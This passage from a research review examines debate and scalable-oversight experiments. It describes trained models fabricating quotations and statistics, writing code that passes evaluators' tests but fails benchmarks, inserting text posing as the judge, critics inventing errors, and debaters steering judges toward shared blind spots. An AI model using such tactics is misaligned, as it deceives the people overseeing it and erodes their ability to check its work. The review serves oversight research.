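| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Assuming it stayed exactly the same, the published figures imply that most or all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accepted wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point increase in approval. In programming, they account for all of the increase. With the reward based on Khan and colleagues' data, accepted wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points as a share of all answers, while accepted correct answers fell by 4.8 points.

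The scoring rule explains some of the 58.5% error rate, which looks worse than guessing. Evaluators rated their confidence in the model's answer on a five-point scale, and a rating of 50% counted as rejection, so an unsure evaluator was marked wrong whenever the answer was correct. The rule cannot explain why evaluators accepted more wrong answers, because acceptance required a rating above 50%.

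Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the individual evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes to read answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. The models could therefore have improved at the tasks, but the approval-based rewards did not lead them to.

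The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers concentrated on a different set of questions early in the human study and later reweighted the results. The models were small, and evaluators had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, but the study did not vary their time or skill.

### The arguments the model learned

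Training made the model better at presenting false evidence. The untrained model also made evidence up, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one example, both versions argued for the wrong answer that redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, would increase publishers' funds. The untrained model gave a vague account of how publishers might save money, while the trained model wrote passages formatted as quotations, with figures in the millions and billions for the benefits to Britain, America and Australia. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated, but the evaluator agreed with the answer and mentioned the statistics.

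The figures were not genuine, and they also concerned national economies rather than publishers' income. Quotation-checking software could flag any passage missing from the source, but it would not detect that the figures were irrelevant to the question. The trained model also selected genuine fragments that seemed to support wrong answers, and evaluators found these hard to reject even after looking them up.

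The model's reasoning also became harder to fault. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it usually stuck to its answer, and its mistakes about cause and effect were less obvious. Judges can normally treat inconsistency as a sign of error, but here training made the model more consistent without correcting the underlying errors.

In programming, too, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even when they failed most of the benchmark's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's checks. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who could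 not follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which these programs tended to pass.

These descriptions come from reading examples and evaluators' comments. Apart from measuring code complexity, Wen and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of argument appeared or test how much it contributed. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on their own model. A method that catches deliberately built deception may therefore not catch habits that a model learned from ordinary feedback.

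### What an opponent might change

The experiment was closer to open consultancy than to debate, because the model had no opponent. Open consultancy relies on the adviser usually choosing the correct answer. Training improved the model's arguments but barely changed which answers it chose.

In a debate, an opponent could have told evaluators that a quotation was missing from the passage or that a program failed on large numbers. Wen and colleagues mention debate as one of several ways to help human evaluators, and note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Their trained model would be useful as the dishonest debater in such a test.

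Later experiments with model judges suggest that an opponent may help the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that when debate improved a judge's decisions, it did so mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. This is the error that became more common after Wen and colleagues' training. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing later rebuttals made almost no difference. But the answers were fixed, so the experiments do not show what would happen once the models had learned to anticipate criticism.

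*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* varied how strongly agents optimized against a judge in a simple task where they chose which parts of an image the judge saw. When the judge stayed the same, its accuracy fell as a single adviser became more capable (consultancy) but stayed level with two opposing agents (debate). Debate barely beat averaging the judge's verdicts over randomly chosen parts of the image. The opponent seemed mainly to limit exploitation of the judge, without helping it reach answers far beyond its own ability. When the judge was retrained alongside the agents, debate and consultancy performed about equally well.

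Developers could keep retraining a reward model on new human verdicts. This would correct cases where the reward model had wrongly predicted which arguments people accept. But if people accept a misleading argument, the new verdicts will train the reward model to score it highly.

### Steering a debate towards the judge's blind spots

Training can also change which questions reach the judge. In recursive debates, such as OpenAI's structured debates, the judge decides only the last and smallest disputed claim. Even a judge who is nearly always right about such claims can be unreliable if the debaters choose which ones the judge decides.

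Suppose judges wrongly decide 2% of small claims in the dishonest side's favor. If a debate ends on a randomly chosen claim, the dishonest side wins 2% of the time. But suppose an argument contains 30 claims, the judge's errors are independent, and the dishonest debater knows which claims the judge will get wrong. The chance that there is at least one such claim is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so a debater who can always steer the debate to one will win about 45% of the time.

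Voudouris describes this weakness in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), a talk on supervising capable AI systems. A judge's random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and urgently call for solutions. They also argue that researchers should test judges on the worst claims an adversary could steer a debate towards, because accuracy on average claims is a poor measure of this danger.

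The UK AI Security Institute had already identified the problem in its plans for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions needed to argue that debate training has made a system safe. A post from the same institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, names systematic human error as a weak point in that argument.

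The post assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that no one knows which ones. This fraction depends on how the questions are chosen. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them strange questions that are mostly of the kind they get wrong. Developers can see which questions the debaters raise, but cannot tell from this how often people answer them correctly.

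The post proposes giving the opponent, Bob, a limited power to overrule the judge. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may claim that people get some questions wrong, up to a fraction ε of all possible questions, and replace the judge's answers to them. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives any set of errors of that size. To stop Bob from changing the set during the debate, the software asks a copy of Bob saved at the start, as in cross-examination, whether to overrule the judge on each question. The software also checks on a sample of ordinary questions that the copy does not overrule the judge too often.

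One commenter asked how to choose ε when the correct answers are unknown. A reply suggested paying expert teams to answer a sample of questions more carefully, or raising ε until the system stopped making progress and then lowering it a little. The second method finds a limit at which the system still makes progress, but it doesn't ensure that human errors fall below that limit.

The same commenter raised a harder objection, that almost every question is narrow compared with the range of all possible questions. For example, everything relevant to why a town closed its old bridge might fit within the ε that Bob may reject. Bob could then overrule every answer that supported Alice, and she would lose even if she were right. The objection assumes that Bob picks the set after hearing the main question, as he does in the post's procedure.

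### The case for juries

Voudouris proposes a partial remedy, which is to replace the single judge with a jury. The idea rests on mathematical results about voting that go back to Condorcet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, several of these results show that groups tend to decide better than individuals under suitable conditions, including that jurors make their mistakes largely independently.

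The table shows what happens when jurors share mistakes. In the first row, each juror has a 70% chance of being right on every question. In the other rows, jurors are right 90% of the time on most subjects but only 10% of the time in a shared blind spot.

| Jurors and questions | One juror | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| A quarter of questions in the blind spot | 70% | 74% | 75% |
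| Three-quarters of questions in the blind spot | 30% | 26% | 25% |

A single juror is equally accurate in the first two rows, but adding jurors helps far more in the first row. The last row shows what could happen if debaters learned to steer towards the blind spot. Adding jurors then makes the verdict less accurate, which is why Voudouris warns that juries can amplify shared biases.

Choosing jurors with different beliefs and training would help if their blind spots differed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups in which most members shared a false belief voted for the wrong answer more often than the right one. Diversity may help less with a bias that nearly everyone has, such as a preference for longer arguments. Developers would also have to train debaters with the jury itself as the judge, since a debater trained to persuade the average person could learn whatever works on most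 jurors.

### Can the opponent expose the trick?

The standard reply to judge hacking is that the opponent can earn a reward by pointing out a misleading move. In the simplest case, suppose two debaters each win half the time, and a misleading move raises a debater's chance of winning to 58.7% unless the opponent exposes it, which lowers the chance to 35%. The move then improves the debater's chances only if the opponent exposes it less than about 37% of the time.

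This defence should work best against plain falsehoods. Michael and colleagues' judges usually turned against a debater caught lying, and an opponent can easily show that a quotation is missing. It is less clear that judges would penalise a debater for using long words or adding a second, weaker reason. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Their debates don't settle whether judges would do so, because the opponent could not reply to the altered arguments.

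A debater rewarded for winning can also answer an opponent's jargon with its own instead of explaining to the judge why the jargon is misleading. This makes the contest even again, and it could be the better strategy when the explanation would be long and the judge may not follow it. Copying the jargon is harmless if judges still weigh the evidence, but it lowers their accuracy if the jargon from both sides leaves too little room for evidence.

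Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a model judge. They expect judge hacking with current models unless developers also restrict what the debaters can do. They think an opponent reduces the problem but is not enough to prevent it.

### The experiment still missing

The direct test would be to train debaters on people's verdicts and then show their debates to new judges. Carro and colleagues, in their October 2026 review of earlier work, list three studies that trained models through debate, but do not describe any of them as using rewards from people. If the list is complete, nobody has yet run this experiment. Wen and colleagues came closest by training a model with a reward model built from human judgments in Khan and colleagues' debate study, but the trained model never faced an opponent.

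Researchers could start with best-of-N selection, which takes less compute than training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* proposes this method, which Khan and colleagues used, as a stand-in for training, and reports that choosing from ten arguments is enough to reveal judge hacking in some cases. With human judges, researchers could fit a reward model to existing verdicts, use it to choose debaters' arguments, and test the debates on judges who had not supplied any of those verdicts. They would need to select arguments for the honest side alone, the dishonest side alone, and both sides. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether selecting the honest side's arguments too restores the accuracy judges lose when only the dishonest side's arguments are selected.

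## What happens when debaters are trained against a model judge

Several teams have trained debaters to persuade an AI judge instead of a person. Like a person, a model judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, and a debater rewarded for winning can learn which arguments cause those errors. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can check whether a debater that wins more often is giving better answers or exploiting the judge's errors.

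The experiments also resemble ordinary training, since in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) a model's judgments replace human ratings as the reward. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

### Training on hidden stories (2023–2024)

Anthropic made the first attempt to train debaters against a model judge in 2023. The debaters learned to win more often on QuALITY questions, but judge accuracy did not improve significantly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first improvement a year later.

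The 2024 team trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to argue against copies of itself in two-round debates. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The reward therefore came indirectly from people, as it did in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments with a single adviser, but no people judged the trained debaters.

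At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The software continued the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's average final confidence in that side, r₁ for the first speech and r₂ for the second. Training then pushed the debater to prefer the first speech with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))). If the first speech led to an average final confidence of 70% and the second to 50%, the target probability was about 80%.

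The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. When it debated itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a single adviser the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The adviser quoted about 70% fewer, though this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The team then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, judge the arguments. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for advisers. The adviser had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the training judge, while the debater had learned arguments that also worked on GPT-4o.

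The results gave little evidence that refutation caused the improvement. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with a single adviser, 75% in double consultancy, where the judge reads both cases but no replies, and 77% in debate. The judge was just as accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-round debates. Having an opponent may have helped mainly by making unsupported claims less rewarding during training.

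### A solver and a critic on mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, one debater, the solver, wrote its own solution to a competition-style mathematics problem instead of defending an assigned answer. The other, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. A longer version let the solver reply before the verdict. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic serves only to make the reward more accurate.

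Kenton and colleagues trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

The researchers trained the solver in three ways: with a critic and a judge, alone with the same judge, and alone with rewards from an answer key. The third shows roughly what training with a perfect judge would achieve. In the first two, they used the answer key only to measure the results.

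They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Among the solutions the judge accepts, TP counts the correct ones and FP counts the wrong ones. Among those it rejects, TN counts the wrong ones and FN counts the correct ones.

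Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of about 0.69. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing without getting more answers right, the judge might accept all 70 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The solver's reward rises from 69% to 94%, but the MCC falls to about 0.39.

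When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, model judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, model judge | 74.7% |
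| Solver alone, answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the model judge and the answer key. The gain at the peak was only two points, but avoiding the later decline may matter more. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and only one run used the answer key. The reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training could explain some of the delay in hacking.

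### What the solver and critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and insert text that seemed to come from another participant, such as the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Training on a fifth of the problems produced hacking sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge can work on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. This would make judge hacking easier to learn than mathematics, and debaters could learn it from just a few problems.

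With a critic, the solver dropped most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic began to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Extra length is one of the tactics Liu and colleagues tested on people, and here a model learned it without being told to. The researchers had to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

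Even with the cap, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles about the wording of the problem and emphatic demands that the judge reject the solution. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The critic behaved the same way under a different prompt, to make the strongest case against the solution.

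Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This makes sense if only the solver's answer matters, but it works poorly for a person who has to learn from the critique.

Ignorance alone does not explain the critic's failures. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for judging solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the model judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment. An opponent that can detect an error may therefore still struggle to convince the judge of it.

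### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it had to rely more on what the players told it. The solver trained alone hacked this judge quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding the solver's reply slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critic.

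The debates got worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted its claims. When the solver could reply, it also made accusations and used heavy emphasis. The judge's MCC still fell about as fast as it had with the standard judge and a critic, but from a lower starting point. With the standard judge, adding a reply had not helped.

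In another test, the solver was prompted to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because it could win more easily by solving the problem. When the weakened judge also faced a critic instructed to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable, but the solver still improved.

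Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test. If earlier training had given a model the goal of misleading people, the model might not abandon it so easily.

Two other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than judging one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

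### Better answers from a less accurate judge

In 2026, another group trained a solver and a critic on an easier set of competition problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, so the group had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

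A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver can learn as long as better solutions are rewarded more than worse ones. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, but a correct solution is three times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. A person relying on the verdicts would discard most of the correct solutions.

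The size of this effect depends on how the critic changes the judge's ranking of solutions. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this by selecting arguments from a large pool rather than training debaters. The pool for each question held 50 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, so the study covered only 28 questions, drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language.

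A weaker model gave the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers first selected the critiques that lowered this probability most, then the solutions that did best against them. They could vary how strongly they selected critiques and solutions.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge rated highly raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On programming, it lowered accuracy even as the judge accepted more solutions. Adding a critique reduced this judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a reply to the critique helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

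Selecting the most damaging critique had no detectable benefit over using an ordinary one. In a follow-up, most of the improvement came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, and looking for the strongest added little except in programming debates with replies. These results appear to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The reason may be that selecting from 50 solutions gives the solver too few chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks, while a long training run gives it enough.

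A published example shows why selecting damaging critiques may not select accurate ones. The solver proposed a general formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching graph. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after an ordinary critique and a 0% chance after the critique selected for being damaging.

The selected critique tested the formula on three points in a row, starting from the middle. It gave the right answer as 4 steps, while the formula gives 6. The solver's formula is wrong, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, although the judge reached the right verdict through a false calculation.

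### Does a better judge hold out longer?

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. If this gap matters more than the judge's own reliability, people will become easier to exploit as models improve. If reliability matters more, selecting and training better judges could provide lasting protection.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations using small models and school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions, and a fixed judge answered yes or no to whether each was correct, with no debate between models. The table shows results for the smaller solver, which started at 33% accuracy. Each judge's threshold was initially set to accept 80% of correct solutions.

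| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted after 100–150 steps | Solver's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points at any stage in any of the 12 pairings of solver and judge. Rewarding the larger solver for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was at least part of the reason that solver had improved less. The smaller solver did not clearly improve even when it was rewarded for correct answers.

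Judges that were better at telling correct from wrong solutions at the start were fooled less in the end (the correlation was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But size alone did not reliably predict this across families, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted far fewer wrong solutions than the OLMo judge of the same size.

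One comparison counts against the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter solver than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, so it should have resisted for at least as long. Instead, it was about 3.5 times quicker to reach the point of accepting half of the wrong solutions it would once have rejected.

However, Wang could not statistically separate the two explanations with 12 pairings. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the solver, and the smaller one was about as good at the problems as the solver. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who are clearly less capable than the system they supervise, the situation debate is meant for.

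The accepted solutions looked ordinary. In one, every step was correct until the end, where the solver added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted it with a score of 0.82. A person would probably notice a solution written to look like the judge's own verdict more easily than they would notice a slip like this in a long calculation.

### When a critic gives a weak judge a better signal

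Training can work only if the judge's verdicts contain useful information. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 without training any models. They looked at whether a critic helped a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers as correct or wrong. The critic could agree with the answer. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the model defended its own answer with no critic.

The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is how often the judge is right when it uses that label and recall is the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. A judge that accepts nearly everything therefore scores badly, even if most of its verdicts are correct.

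The table includes mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June. "Answer only" means that the judge saw the solution without further defence or criticism. The last column compares debate with consultancy.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 points |
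| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
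| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. But consultancy is a misleading baseline on mathematics, because every judge did worse after hearing the model defend its answer than when it saw the answer alone. For the gpt-oss pair, debate only brought the judge back to how well it did with the answer alone.

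The May paper, which covered code and puzzles, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three pairings that benefited, judges checked the answer for themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts examined after debates. Adding a critic cut this share from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge, which summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it.

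Judges still depended on the critic despite checking. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges mostly accepted the critic's view with little scrutiny.

Michael, whose team ran the human debates of 2023, raised two objections online. The first was that debate could score higher on macro-F1 just because judges accept fewer answers when they hear a critic. This objection mostly fails, because accuracy also improved significantly in the same five rows, though by less. The second was that a critic free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial.

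This second objection limits what the results can show about training. A critic's opinion is informative only if the critic sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding once it earned a reward for every rejection. A judge that had learned to follow the critic's opinion would then reject almost everything, so the gains that Elasky and colleagues measured might disappear under this kind of training.

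### How much applies to human judges

Human and model judges can respond differently to the same kind of debate. When Carro and colleagues showed debates to models without telling them what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human judges in the same study started with far lower accuracy and improved. If debates can move two models' accuracy in opposite directions, neither model is a safe guide to which arguments will mislead people.

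The particular tricks are therefore the finding least likely to transfer to human judges. People may dismiss a critique written in capital letters but still trust an invented quotation. It seems more likely that a debater trained against people would also find whatever the judge rewards by mistake and use it more. Wen and colleagues' results with people are consistent with this, although their model had no opponent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a debater trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find such mistakes unless something prevents it. Their experiments support this for one model judge.

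Critics also have an easier job in mathematics and code, where a judge can recompute a sum or run a counterexample, and one error often settles the question. If the question is whether a research plan is sound, a critic can always name a possible weakness, and the judge may be unable to tell whether it is fatal or minor. The researchers would also have no answer key for checking whether accuracy had begun to fall.

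A more basic obstacle is the number of verdicts that training needs. Each of Wang's training steps used 64 solutions, so even a short run of 150 steps on school mathematics needed 9,600 verdicts. At ten minutes each, these would take people 1,600 hours. Khan and colleagues' main experiment collected only 953 human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues note that a single attempt at a long task can now take millions of tokens, and they consider fast human judgments of such work hopelessly impractical.

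Training on human verdicts would therefore almost certainly use a reward model. The experiments with model judges are most relevant to the errors a reward model makes on its own, and less relevant to those it copies from people.

Kenton and colleagues see people mainly as designers of the debate's rules and auditors of its results. Auditors would have to decide whether to check the critiques or the solver's answers, and that choice could affect their conclusions. In the run where the weakened judge faced a deliberately misleading critic, the solver's answers improved even though the critic invented errors throughout.
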